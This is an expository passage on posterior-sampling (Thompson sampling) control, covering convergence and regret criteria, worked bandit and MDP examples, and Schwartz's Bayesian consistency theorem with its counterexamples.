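# Posterior-sampling control and the consistency of Bayesian decision procedures under a known prior

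## Controlling a system whose model is unknown

Posterior-sampling control, more commonly called Thompson sampling, is a way of choosing actions in a system whose workings are uncertain. The controller keeps a probability distribution over possible models, draws one model from it at random, and acts as would be best if that model were true. After a while it updates the distribution with what it has observed and draws again. Companies use the method to choose advertisements and recommendations, among other things (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*).

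The theoretical question is whether such a controller eventually acts as well as one that knew the true model from the start. Statistics has long had theorems on when a Bayesian observer's beliefs converge to the truth, but most of them assume that the observer does not influence the data. A controller's data depend on its actions, and an action it never takes produces no data. Each choice therefore affects both the immediate reward and the information available later, which creates the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

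### States, actions and rewards

At each time step t, the controller chooses an action and the system responds with an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the record of all past actions, observations and rewards. A policy π is a rule that maps the history to the next action, possibly at random. A model θ is a hypothesis about the system that gives the probability of each observation and reward for every history and action. The true model is θ*. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses this general setting, in which no situation has to occur twice.

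Most of the theory also assumes that the system is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. At each step, the controller sees the current state s and chooses an action a. The system then moves to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′) and gives a reward drawn from the distribution R(s, a). Both the transition probabilities and the reward distribution depend only on s and a.

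*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) uses a small standard example called Chain, which has five states in a row. Action a moves the system one state along and gives no reward, except in the last state, where the system stays in place and the reward is 10. Action b returns the system to the first state and gives a reward of 2. One time in five, the system responds as if the controller had chosen the other action.

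How good a policy is depends on how we add up its rewards. The discounted return is rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. The average reward is the limit of total reward divided by the number of steps, and no finite stretch of bad luck or bad choices affects it. For tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, the natural measure is the total reward within one such episode.

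An optimal policy for a model is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. If the model is known, finding one is a computation, called planning. In a discounted MDP, let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. These values satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a)] + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Dynamic programming solves the equations by substituting estimates into the right-hand side over and over, and the optimal action in s is then the one with the largest Q(s, a). In Chain the optimal policy is always to choose a, which earns 3.68 per step on average. Always choosing b earns about 1.60. A controller that has never reached the far end has seen only evidence in favour of b.

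### Learning from self-chosen actions

The prior w(θ) is the probability that the controller gives each model before it has seen anything. The likelihood is the probability of an observation under a given model, given the action that preceded it. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

w(θ | action, observation) = w(θ) · P(observation | action, θ) / Σ w(θ′) · P(observation | action, θ′),

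where the sum runs over all models θ′. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next step.

The choice of action is not itself evidence about the system. The controller chooses using only the history and perhaps a random number, so, given the history, the action has the same probability under every model, and that probability cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. The choice does determine which likelihoods enter the calculation.

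Suppose a doctor has two treatments, A and B, and two models of how often they succeed:

| Model | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| θ₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The best policy is to give A under θ₁ and B under θ₂. Each model has a prior probability of 0.5. If the doctor gives A and it succeeds, the posterior probability of θ₁ is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. If A fails, it is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2. If the doctor gives B, both models assign the same probability to each outcome, so the posterior stays at 0.5 no matter how many patients receive B.

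A realistic prior covers many more models, and it may relate their parts, so that learning about one part gives information about others. Gopalan and Mannor (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a queue of data packets that a controller can serve fast or slowly. If only the packet arrival rate is unknown, every change in the queue's length gives information about every state, including states the queue has never been in. At the other extreme, if the prior treats each pair of state and action as a separate unknown, the controller has to visit each pair to learn about it.

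### The posterior-sampling rule

The algorithm is short:

1. Draw a model θ at random from the current posterior.
2. Plan: compute a policy that is optimal for θ.
3. Act on that policy for a stretch of time.
4. Update the posterior with the actions and observations of that stretch.
5. Go back to step 1.

In the example, after one success with A, the controller draws θ₁ with probability 0.8 and gives A, or draws θ₂ with probability 0.2 and gives B. More generally, the probability that it follows a policy equals the posterior probability that the policy is optimal (ties aside). Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three actions. The controller has tried the first two a thousand times each, with success rates near 0.6 and 0.4, and the third only a few times, with an expected rate of about 0.4. Posterior sampling picks them with probabilities of roughly 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third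 actions have about the same expected success rate, but only the third still has a fair chance of being the best. To choose an action, the controller draws a plausible success rate for each one. Russo and colleagues warn against the common misreading that it simulates a success or a failure.

How long to keep each draw is a design choice. The simplest option is to redraw at every step, as in Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's Bayesian control rule, which they derive from a relative-entropy criterion. For tasks that come in episodes, the obvious choice is one draw per episode. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) and *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) analyse this version. For tasks that never restart, Strens proposed redrawing every N steps, with N tied to how far ahead the controller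 needs to plan. Leike and colleagues make this precise with the effective horizon, the number of steps after which less than a fraction ε of the total discount weight remains. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the effective horizon is 29 steps.

In two further rules, the timing of each redraw depends on the data. Gopalan and Mannor's controller redraws each time the system returns to a reference state. The controller in *Bayesian Optimal Control of Smoothly Parameterized Systems* (Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari, 2014) redraws when a measure of accumulated information has doubled.

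Some plans bring reward only if the controller carries them through, so it should not always redraw at once. In Chain, getting from the first state to the last takes four moves without reward. If a quarter of the draws favour going there, and we ignore slips and anything the controller learns on the way, a controller that keeps its draw arrives with probability 1/4. One that redraws at every step needs four favourable draws in a row, which has probability 1/256. Strens described this as testing a hypothesis through a coherent course of action before forming a new one. But a controller that keeps its draw for a long stretch goes on acting on a model that newer data may already have discredited.

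William R. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for allocating patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. Researchers mostly ignored it for decades, though several rediscovered it independently. Strens applied it to decision processes under the name "Bayesian dynamic programming". On Chain, Strens's controller collected a reward of 3,158 in its first 1,000 steps and 3,611 in the next 1,000, compared with 3,677 for the optimal policy. A standard learning method, which mostly took the action it estimated to be best and occasionally took a random one, still collected only 1,602 in its eighth 1,000 steps, almost exactly what always choosing b would yield. Strens also stated, without proof, that Bayesian dynamic programming always converges to the optimal policy when the states are discrete and the system does not change over time.

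### Two other ways of using a posterior

The alternative to posterior sampling that takes the least computation is to reduce the posterior to a single best estimate, such as its mean or its most probable model, and plan as if that estimate were the truth. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence, and researchers who study bandits (problems like the doctor's, with actions but no changing state) call it the greedy rule. It needs one planning computation per update, just as posterior sampling needs one per draw, but it discards the spread of the posterior. After a single failure of A in the example, the expected success rate of A is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is below B's 0.4. The greedy doctor therefore switches to B and never returns to A, because B's outcomes provide no information, whereas the sampling doctor still gives A to one patient in five.

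The other alternative is the Bayes-optimal controller, the policy with the highest expected reward under the prior, including the value of what it will learn. In principle, one can find it by treating the posterior as part of the state. The controller can calculate the probability that an action leads to each new system state and posterior, so the problem becomes ordinary planning over these enlarged states. Unlike the optimal policy for a known MDP, the solution depends on the whole history through the posterior. Even this controller can stop learning before it has found the best action.

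The enlarged problem is usually far too big to solve. With two actions and two outcomes there are four possible continuations at each step, so there are about a trillion histories of length 20. In a problem like the doctor's, many of these histories lead to the same posterior, which makes the calculation smaller. This helps much less in an MDP with unknown transitions. With ten states and two actions, a table of how often each transition has occurred has 200 entries, and the controller needs a plan for every possible set of counts. Strens, and later Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari, describe the exact solution as an intractable integral over courses of action, except in a few special cases.

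Posterior sampling avoids this because each draw leaves only one ordinary MDP to solve. As Osband and colleagues point out, it is not an approximation to the Bayes-optimal controller. It can also do noticeably worse. Suppose the doctor gives θ₁ a probability of 0.8 and has one patient left. Nothing learned now will be of use, so the Bayes-optimal choice is A, with an expected success rate of 0.68. Posterior sampling still explores, giving B one time in five, and so averages only 0.62.

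### Two readings of the prior

Authors attach two different meanings to w, and results proved under one do not automatically hold under the other.

On the first reading, w describes real variation. Some process drew θ* from w, and the controller uses that same w. This is the known-prior assumption. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari give the example of a factory that fits the same controller to every unit it makes. The manufacturer knows the statistics of the slight differences between units, and cares more about average performance than about the worst unit. Osband and colleagues make the known-prior assumption, as do Goo and Hong. Their guarantees are averages over the draw of the true model, the controller's own draws and the system's random responses. Their proofs use the fact that, under this assumption, the true model and the model that the controller draws have exactly the same distribution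 given the history.

On the second reading, θ* is fixed rather than drawn from a distribution, and w is a setting of the algorithm, like a step size. Gopalan and Mannor take this view and call the prior "fictitious". A guarantee under this reading has to hold for each fixed θ* that meets its conditions, whatever probability w gives to other models.

A small average loss over the prior can hide a large loss under a particular model. Suppose a controller loses at most 10 units of reward on average over the prior, compared with a controller that knows the true model. If some model has prior probability 0.001, the bound still allows a loss of 10,000 when that model is the true one. If w is continuous, so that each model has probability zero, the bound alone implies nothing about any particular θ*. Goo and Hong's theorem for MDPs with finitely many states and actions bounds the average loss, and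 it holds for every prior, even one that puts little probability near the true model, because models with little prior probability have little weight in the average. Gopalan and Mannor's result bounds the loss under a particular θ*, and it requires w to put enough probability near θ*.

### Measuring the distance between models

"Near" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how fast data from one distribution count against another. For a true distribution p and a rival q over the same outcomes y, it is

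KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y) / q(y)),

the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the data come from p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

If a coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 80 percent of the time, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223 nats per toss. After 31 tosses the expected log ratio is about 6.9, which corresponds to odds of a thousand to one for the fair coin. The divergence is not symmetric. It is 0.193 if the coin has the 80 percent bias and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite when the rival gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen.

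The divergence between a controller's candidate models depends on the action it takes. If θ₁ is the true model, each use of treatment A gives the doctor an average of 0.83 nats of evidence against θ₂, and each use of B gives none.

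## What it means for a controller to converge

A doctor who gives every patient B never learns which model is true. If θ₂ is true, B is the better treatment, so no patient is worse off. Learning the true model is therefore different from acting well, and theorems about posterior sampling differ in which of the two they establish.

Most of the definitions use the value gap. Let V*(h) be the highest expected discounted return that any policy can obtain in the true model after history h, and let V^π(h) be the expected return of the controller's own policy π. The value gap at time t is

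Dₜ = V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and both returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, so the gap also lies between 0 and 1. Both returns start from the history the controller has produced, so the gap excludes rewards lost before time t.

| Sense of convergence | Condition |
|---|---|
| Posterior consistency | The posterior probability of θ* tends to 1, with probability 1 |
| Convergence of actions | The probability of taking an action that is optimal for θ* tends to 1 |
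| Strong asymptotic optimality | Dₜ tends to 0, with probability 1 |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected value of Dₜ tends to 0 |
| Asymptotic optimality in probability | For every ε > 0, the probability that Dₜ exceeds ε tends to 0 |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The time average (D₁ + … + Dₜ)/t tends to 0, with probability 1 |
| Sublinear regret | Regret after m steps, divided by m, tends to 0 |

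The strong and weak versions come from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

### Learning the truth and choosing the right action

*Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) calls the first condition complete learning. This condition makes sense when there are finitely or countably many models. For a continuum, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ* must instead tend to 1.

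When there are finitely many models and the controller draws a new one from the posterior at every step, complete learning implies that the probability of a suboptimal action goes to zero. The controller can choose a suboptimal action only when it draws a wrong model, so this probability is at most one minus the posterior probability of θ*. Adelman and colleagues simulated a case with two actions, whose average rewards are 0.3 and 0.8 under the true model and 0.5 and 0.4 under the only other model. Each model had a prior probability of 0.5. Averaged over 100 runs, the controller had identified the true model after about 40 steps, and from then on it always took the better action.

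The converse fails. Suppose the doctor's problem has a third model θ₃, with success rates of 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, and each model has a prior probability of 1/3. Suppose also that θ₁, with rates of 0.8 and 0.4, is true. A is best under both θ₁ and θ₃, so the sampling doctor gives B only after drawing θ₂. Each use of A counts against θ₂ on average, so its posterior probability eventually falls exponentially and the doctor gives B only finitely many times. After the last use of B, no observation separates θ₁ from θ₃. If B went to a single patient and failed, the odds of θ₁ to θ₃ stay at 0.6 to 0.9, or 2 to 3. The probability of the false model θ₃ then approaches 0.6, even though every later patient gets the best treatment.

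Not knowing B's exact success rate is harmless as long as the task stays the same. If the hospital ran out of A, the doctor would need to know whether B succeeds 40 percent of the time or 10 percent. Leike and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which the posterior concentrates on models indistinguishable from the true one, but generally not on the true one itself.

Ortega and Braun's convergence theorem for the Bayesian control rule concerns the probabilities of actions. Convergence in this sense can be too strict a requirement when many actions are nearly equally good. Suppose a dose x succeeds with probability 0.8 − (x − 0.5)², and patient t receives the dose 0.5 + 1/(2t). No patient gets exactly the best dose, 0.5, so the probability of an optimal action is always zero. Yet the value gap is only 0.0025 for the tenth patient and tends to zero.

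### Convergence in mean and with probability 1

Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, convergence in mean and convergence in probability are equivalent. For any ε > 0, the average gap is at most ε plus the probability that the gap exceeds ε, and that probability is at most the average gap divided by ε.

Strong asymptotic optimality is a stricter requirement, and Leike and colleagues give an example in which posterior sampling is optimal in mean but not strongly. The controller can stay at a base, where it receives a reward of 1/2 per step, or make an excursion that starts with two unrewarded moves. Excursions never lead to a larger reward in the true model, but in the k-th rival model they do after time k. A failed excursion rules out only the rivals for which time k has already passed. The controller therefore always has untested rivals left, and it eventually samples one and makes another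 excursion.

After the first move, the controller could still turn back, but it continues because it is following the policy of the model it drew. At this point the value gap is at least (γ − γ²)/2, which is 0.045 for γ = 0.9. With probability 1 the controller makes infinitely many such excursions, so the gap does not converge to zero. However, the excursions become rare enough that the probability of the controller being on one at time t tends to zero.

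Convergence in mean may be enough for a manufacturer with thousands of independent units, because it means that at any late enough time only a small fraction of them is expected to be doing badly. Someone who owns one unit and wants its serious mistakes to end needs the strong version.

### A bandit with logarithmic regret and no convergence

Regret compares undiscounted total rewards. After m steps, it is the highest expected total reward any policy could have collected in the true model, minus the controller's expected total. Sublinear regret means the average loss per step goes to zero, even if the total loss grows without limit.

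Leike and colleagues use a two-armed bandit to distinguish this from convergence of value. One arm always gives a reward of 0 and the other always gives a reward of 1. The controller pulls the bad arm at times 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good arm at all other times. Its regret after m steps is the number of powers of two up to m, which grows logarithmically and is 10 after a thousand steps and 20 after a million.

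At time 2ⁿ, however, the controller gives up a full unit of reward. The immediate reward has weight 1 − γ in the normalised return, so the gap is at least 1 − γ, or 0.1 for γ = 0.9, no matter how large n is. The example is deterministic, so convergence in mean and convergence with probability 1 are equivalent, and both fail. The time average of the gap does converge to 0, so the controller is weakly asymptotically optimal. A bad pull j steps ahead adds (1 − γ)γʲ to the current gap, and these amounts sum to 1 over all j, so each bad pull adds at most 1 to the sum of the gaps. Twenty bad pulls in a million steps therefore give an average gap of about 0.00002.

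The fixed schedule prevents convergence. Suppose instead that the controller pulls the bad arm at time t with probability 1/t, independently of its earlier choices. It makes about 14 bad pulls on average in the first million steps, and infinitely many in the long run. But V^π averages over the controller's future random choices, so the gap at time t is at most 1/t and tends to zero. Two controllers with similar regret can therefore differ in whether they converge.

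A controller that does not know the arms cannot stop exploring. Adelman and colleagues cite Lai and Robbins (1985), who showed that the regret of a bandit algorithm grows at least in proportion to ln m, where m is the number of plays. For general environments, Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discounting is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) achieves strong asymptotic optimality for bounded effective horizons by exploring at random, with a probability that tends to zero.

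Weak optimality does not follow from optimality in mean either. A counterexample uses the same two arms and divides time into blocks, where block n starts at time 2ⁿ and lasts 2ⁿ steps. With probability 1/n the controller pulls the bad arm throughout block n, and otherwise it pulls the good arm throughout. The chance of a bad pull at time t tends to zero as t grows, so the expected gap does too. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and the choices for different blocks are independent, so with probability 1 the controller pulls the bad arm throughout infinitely many blocks. At the end of each of these blocks, it has pulled the bad arm in more than half of all steps so far, and the average gap is again about 1/2 or higher. Its regret is still sublinear, because regret is an average over runs.

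### An irreversible first choice

In the bandit, a mistake affects the reward in only one step. Adelman and colleagues look at the opposite extreme. At time 0 the controller chooses between A and B, receives nothing, and then stays with that choice forever. It earns 1 in every later period if the choice matches the true model, and 0 otherwise.

The first reward reveals the truth, so the posterior probability of the true model jumps to 1. From then on only one action is available, which makes it the optimal one, and the value gap is exactly zero. By every criterion in the table except regret, the controller has converged after a single reward. Yet if the true model had a prior probability of p, posterior sampling chooses wrongly with probability 1 − p, and its expected regret over n periods is

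(n − 1)(1 − p).

For p = 0.5 and n = 1,001, regret is 500 units, and it keeps growing in proportion to time. In a variant where the reward for a correct choice increases by 1 every period, regret grows faster than linearly.

Linear regret does not indicate bad control in this problem, because regret is measured against a controller that is given the correct model, and no controller without that information could match it. If both models are equally likely, any controller picks the right one half the time, so they all have the same regret averaged over the prior. In the episodic problems of Osband and colleagues, the restart limits the damage of a wrong choice to a single episode.

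### Past loss, state regret and residual regret

To separate what a controller can still change from what it cannot, Adelman and colleagues split the regret at an arbitrary period n. Let sₙ be the state in that period and π* the optimal policy for θ*. Returns now appear without the factor 1 − γ, and the split values all amounts as of period n, which means dividing the discounted regret at time 0 by γⁿ. The total is the sum of three parts:

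- Past loss is the reward lost in periods 0 to n − 1.
- State regret is the expected V*(sₙ) if π* has run from the start, minus the expected V*(sₙ) if the controller has. It is the lasting cost of having reached a worse state, even with perfect play from now on.
- Residual regret is the expected V*(sₙ) under the controller, minus the return that the controller actually expects from period n onwards.

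A second example from the same paper puts numbers on the parts. The first choice is again irreversible, but the controller can still pick between two actions afterwards. B is the true model. After choosing B, an informed controller receives a reward of 1 per period. After A, the two actions give rewards of 0 and 0.5. Suppose the controller starts with A and then tries the action with reward 0. That reward identifies the true model, and the controller receives 0.5 per period from period 2 on.

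With γ = 0.9 and a split at n = 2, the past loss is one unit from period 1, worth 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 in period 2. Perfect play is worth 10 from the good state and 5 from the bad one, so the state regret is 5. The residual regret is 0. The sum is 6.11, which matches the direct calculation. The informed controller's return at time 0 is 9 and the other's is 4.05, and the difference of 4.95 divided by γ² = 0.81 is 6.11.

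Treating residual regret as a part of regret is new, but in 1987 Schäl had already introduced the condition that it vanishes, under the name asymptotic discount optimality. His definition requires the absolute difference between the controller's expected return from period n and the expected V*(sₙ) to tend to zero from every initial state. No policy can exceed V*, so the absolute value is redundant and the difference is the residual regret. It is also the expected value gap divided by 1 − γ. For a Markov decision process with a fixed discount factor, Schäl's criterion is therefore the same as asymptotic optimality in mean.

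Control theorists use an asymptotic criterion because of discounting. González-Hernández, López-Martínez and Minjárez-Sosa (2009) explain in *Approximation, Estimation and Control of Stochastic Systems* that a discounted total depends most on the first actions, when the controller knows least. In general, no learning controller can match the informed optimum over those first steps, so control theorists ask for optimal behaviour after a learning period. They also apply the criterion to other methods. *Adaptive control of continuous-time linear stochastic systems with discounted cost criterion* (1991) shows that a form of certainty equivalence meets it.

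To check the criterion, it is enough to look at single steps. The one-step loss in state s is V*(s) minus the expected return from taking the chosen action once and playing optimally afterwards. Residual regret at period n is the discounted sum of all later expected one-step losses:

Residual regret(n) = Σ γᵗ⁻ⁿ · E[one-step loss at t], summed over t ≥ n.

Since the losses are bounded, this sum tends to zero exactly when the one-step loss tends to zero in probability. A controller that draws θ* has no one-step loss, so for posterior sampling with finitely many models and a fresh draw at each step, the sum tends to zero if the probability of drawing a wrong model does. Adelman and colleagues use this to prove an exponential bound on residual regret, under conditions that exclude their own irreversible example. They also define residual regret for a single run, which corresponds to strong optimality,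 but they have to assume that a limit exists, and it does not exist in the excursion example of Leike and colleagues.

### Choosing a criterion

In a clinical trial, the first patients matter as much as the last, so regret from the start is the natural measure. For a machine tested before it goes into service, the budget already covers losses during testing, and residual regret describes how it will perform for the buyer. Posterior consistency matters most when someone will later use the learned model for a different task.

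Adelman and colleagues defend residual regret as the only part of the regret that a controller can influence in period n. That is correct, but in period 0 the controller could still influence all of the regret. Suppose the irreversible problem also offers a test that takes one period, yields no reward and reveals the true model. The optimal policy under either model skips the test, so posterior sampling never uses it. With equal prior probabilities and γ = 0.9, posterior sampling guesses immediately, for an expected return of 4.5. A controller that tests first gets 8.1, and one that knew the model from the start would get 9. Without discounting, the expected regret of posterior sampling grows by half a unit per period, while the regret of testing first is one unit in total. Yet both controllers have zero residual regret from period 2 on.

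Asymptotic optimality also fails to penalize irreversible mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent still counts as optimal if it enters a "hell" state it cannot escape, since no policy does better from there. The criterion can also require dangerous experiments. According to a lemma in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), an agent that is weakly optimal in all computable environments tries every computable policy infinitely often, for any fixed number of steps, unless the true environment offers something close to permanent maximal reward.

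Sublinear regret does account for the loss from a trap, because the comparison starts at the first step. It follows from optimality in mean only if the system lets the controller recover from its mistakes and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time, as Leike and colleagues show. Even so, a sublinear bound without a rate allows a finite loss of any size. A controller that wastes its first million steps can still satisfy every condition in the table, although at γ = 0.9 those steps account for almost all of the discounted return from time 0.

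## Posterior consistency and the Kullback-Leibler support condition

Some controllers learn from data that their actions do not affect. For example, a shop that takes back-orders sees each day's demand regardless of its stock. The classical theory of Bayesian consistency applies directly to such data. Its central result is from Schwartz's *On Bayes Procedures* (1965). *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes this result as the basis for many modern results on models with infinitely many parameters. Doob had shown in 1949 that the posterior concentrates around the true model, except for a set of true models with prior probability zero. Schwartz gave conditions that guarantee this for a particular θ*.

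### Schwartz's theorem

Let the observations y₁, y₂, … be independent draws from the true distribution p(y | θ*), and write KL(θ*‖θ) for the divergence between the true distribution and that of model θ. Let U be an open neighbourhood of θ*. In the form given by Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, the theorem has two conditions:

1. KL support: for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the models with KL(θ*‖θ) < ε.
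2. Tests: for each n there is a function φₙ of the first n observations, with values between 0 and 1, such that the expected value of φₙ under θ* tends to 0 and the expected value of 1 − φₙ tends to 0 uniformly over all models outside U.

Then, with probability 1, the posterior probability of U tends to 1.

One can read φₙ as the probability of rejecting θ* after seeing the data. Under the second condition, a statistician could use the same test to distinguish θ* from all the distant models with vanishing error. The prior appears only in the first condition and U only in the second.

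A coin shows what KL support requires. Suppose the coin is fair and the prior for the probability of heads is uniform on [0, 1]. For a model with bias 1/2 + δ, the divergence is

KL = −½ · ln(1 − 4δ²).

The KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin with heads probability 1/2 + δ is below 0.02 when 4δ² < 1 − exp(−0.04) ≈ 0.0392, or |δ| < 0.099. The neighbourhood therefore runs from about 0.401 to 0.599, and its prior probability is about 0.198. For a radius of 0.001, the probability is about 0.045. For every ε > 0, the neighbourhood is an interval around 1/2 with positive prior probability, so the fair coin is in the KL support of the uniform prior.

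For the tests, let U be the set of biases within 0.1 of 1/2, and suppose we reject fairness if the share of heads differs from 1/2 by more than 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its mean, limits the probability of rejecting a fair coin to 2·exp(−0.005n). The probability of accepting fairness when the bias is outside U is at most exp(−0.005n). After 2,000 tosses, both probabilities are below one in ten thousand.

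### The proof

Write Lₙ(θ) for the likelihood of the first n observations under θ divided by their likelihood under θ*. The evidence ratio is its average over the prior,

Jₙ = ∫ Lₙ(θ) w(dθ),

and Jₙ(Uᶜ) is the same integral restricted to the models outside U. Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of Uᶜ equal to Jₙ(Uᶜ)/Jₙ. The proof shows that the numerator shrinks faster than the denominator.

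KL support keeps the denominator, the evidence ratio Jₙ, from shrinking exponentially. By the law of large numbers, (1/n)·ln Lₙ(θ) tends to −KL(θ*‖θ). If a model's divergence is below ε/2, then exp(nε)·Lₙ(θ) eventually exceeds exp(nε/2), so it grows without limit. KL support gives the set of such models positive prior probability, so Fatou's lemma, which bounds the limit of an integral from below, implies that exp(nε)·Jₙ also grows without limit. Hence, for every ε > 0, with probability 1, Jₙ > exp(−nε) for all large enough n.

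For the fair coin, the evidence ratio declines much more slowly than this bound. If 1,000 tosses give exactly 500 heads, the ratio under the uniform prior is about 0.04, whereas the bound, exp(−1,000 × 0.02), is about two billionths.

The tests bound the numerator. The first step is to make their errors exponentially small. If a test on m observations has both error probabilities below 1/4, running it on n/m separate blocks and taking a majority vote reduces both to at most exp(−n/(8m)). So for some D > 0 and all large n, both error probabilities are at most exp(−nD).

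Taking an expectation under θ* of something multiplied by Lₙ(θ) amounts to taking the expectation under θ. Therefore

E[(1 − φₙ)·Jₙ(Uᶜ)] ≤ ∫ E_θ[1 − φₙ] w(dθ) ≤ exp(−nD),

where the integral runs over the models outside U. By Markov's inequality, (1 − φₙ)·Jₙ(Uᶜ) exceeds exp(−nD/2) with probability at most exp(−nD/2). These probabilities have a finite sum over n, so with probability 1 the excess occurs only finitely often (the Borel–Cantelli lemma). The same argument shows that φₙ tends to 0 with probability 1.

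Now choose ε = D/4. For all large n,

w(Uᶜ | y₁, …, yₙ) ≤ φₙ + exp(−nD/2)/exp(−nD/4) = φₙ + exp(−nD/4),

and the right-hand side tends to 0.

The last step also shows why every KL neighbourhood needs positive prior probability, however small its radius. A smaller U is harder to test, so D is smaller, and the evidence must stay above a curve that falls more slowly. For the coin, D is about 0.005 and ε is about 0.00125, so the argument relies on biases within about 0.018 of one half.

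Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, replace the tests with affinity, a measure of overlap between densities. The affinity of f and g is ∫√(fg), which is 1 if they agree and less otherwise. If the affinity between the truth and every mixture of models in a set is below some δ < 1, then over n observations it is below δⁿ. The evidence for the set then shrinks exponentially by the same Markov argument.

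### When distant models cannot be tested

One of Schwartz's examples shows why the theorem needs the second condition. The parameter θ has a uniform prior on [1, 2), and its true value is 1. Observations are uniform on [0, 1) if θ = 1, and on [0, 2/θ) otherwise.

If the true value is θ = 1, all observations lie below 1, and the likelihood of any other θ is (θ/2)ⁿ, which is largest for θ near 2. The posterior mean is about 1.83 after 10 observations and 1.98 after 98, and it tends to 2. The KL condition holds, since the divergence is ln(2/θ) and the prior gives positive probability to every interval just below 2. But no test can separate θ = 1 from values near 2, because the data have almost the same distribution under both. A prior that puts positive probability on θ = 1 itself restores consistency.

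The failure here is in the label θ, so a controller that only needs to predict the observations is unaffected, because the predictions still converge to the right ones. In richer models the definition of "near" matters more, and two are common. A weak neighbourhood of the truth contains the models that give approximately the right averages for finitely many chosen bounded, continuous functions of the data. A total variation neighbourhood is smaller because its models must give approximately the right probability to every event at once.

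For weak neighbourhoods the tests always exist, because one can compare sample averages with their true values, as with the coin, so KL support alone is enough. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the two kinds of neighbourhood are equivalent, and any prior that assigns positive probability to every open set of distributions is consistent. The distinction therefore does not arise for data on transitions between finitely many states.

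With continuous observations, a prior can satisfy the KL condition and still fail to give consistency in the stronger sense. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999) constructed such a prior in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*. It gives too much probability to densities that jump up close to each data point and drop again just beside it.

A simpler prior has the same defect, and its evidence is easy to calculate. Let the truth be the uniform density on [0, 1].

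- Half the prior goes to the sloping densities 1 + θ(2x − 1), where θ lies between 0 and 1 and has a prior density proportional to exp(−1/θ).
- The other half goes to "combs". A comb divides [0, 1] into N equal cells, picks half of them at random, and has density 2 on those and 0 on the rest. The prior probability of N cells falls off as 1/N².

The Kullback-Leibler condition holds because a sloping density has a divergence of about θ²/6 from the truth, and the prior gives positive probability to every interval of θ next to 0. Each comb density is at a total variation distance of 1/2 from the truth.

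Suppose N is much larger than n². A random comb then covers all n observations with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, and if it does, its likelihood is 2ⁿ times that of the truth. These factors cancel, so the evidence ratio for the fine combs as a group is about equal to their prior probability, which is of order 1/n².

The evidence for the sloping densities comes mostly from values of θ near (3/n)^(1/3), and it shrinks roughly as exp(−1.04·n^(1/3)). After a million observations, the evidence ratio is about 10⁻¹² for the combs and 10⁻⁴⁵ for the sloping densities, give or take several powers of ten, so almost all of the posterior is on combs. An observation in a gap soon rules out any single comb, but finer ones always remain.

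The combs still give nearly the right probability to any fixed interval, as weak consistency requires. A controller that used one of them to choose actions would lose little if its reward varied smoothly with the observation. It could lose a lot if its reward depended on fine detail, because it would choose actions to exploit gaps that the true distribution does not have.

Barron and colleagues prevent this by limiting the prior. For each n there must be a set of well-behaved densities outside which the prior probability is exponentially small in n. Upper bounding functions must cover that set, and their number can grow at most like exp(cn) for a small enough c. With these limits and KL support, the posterior converges in Hellinger distance, which tends to zero exactly when total variation does. Choi and Ramamoorthi also describe Walker's condition, which requires that the model space can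 be divided into arbitrarily small pieces Aᵢ for which Σ√w(Aᵢ) is finite.

### Priors that miss the truth

A prior can give positive probability to every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth and still lead to a false model. The first well-known example is in Freedman's 1963 paper, *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*. Freedman considered Doob's theorem fully satisfactory under the known-prior assumption. For a fixed true model, however, one has to know which models are in the theorem's exceptional set.

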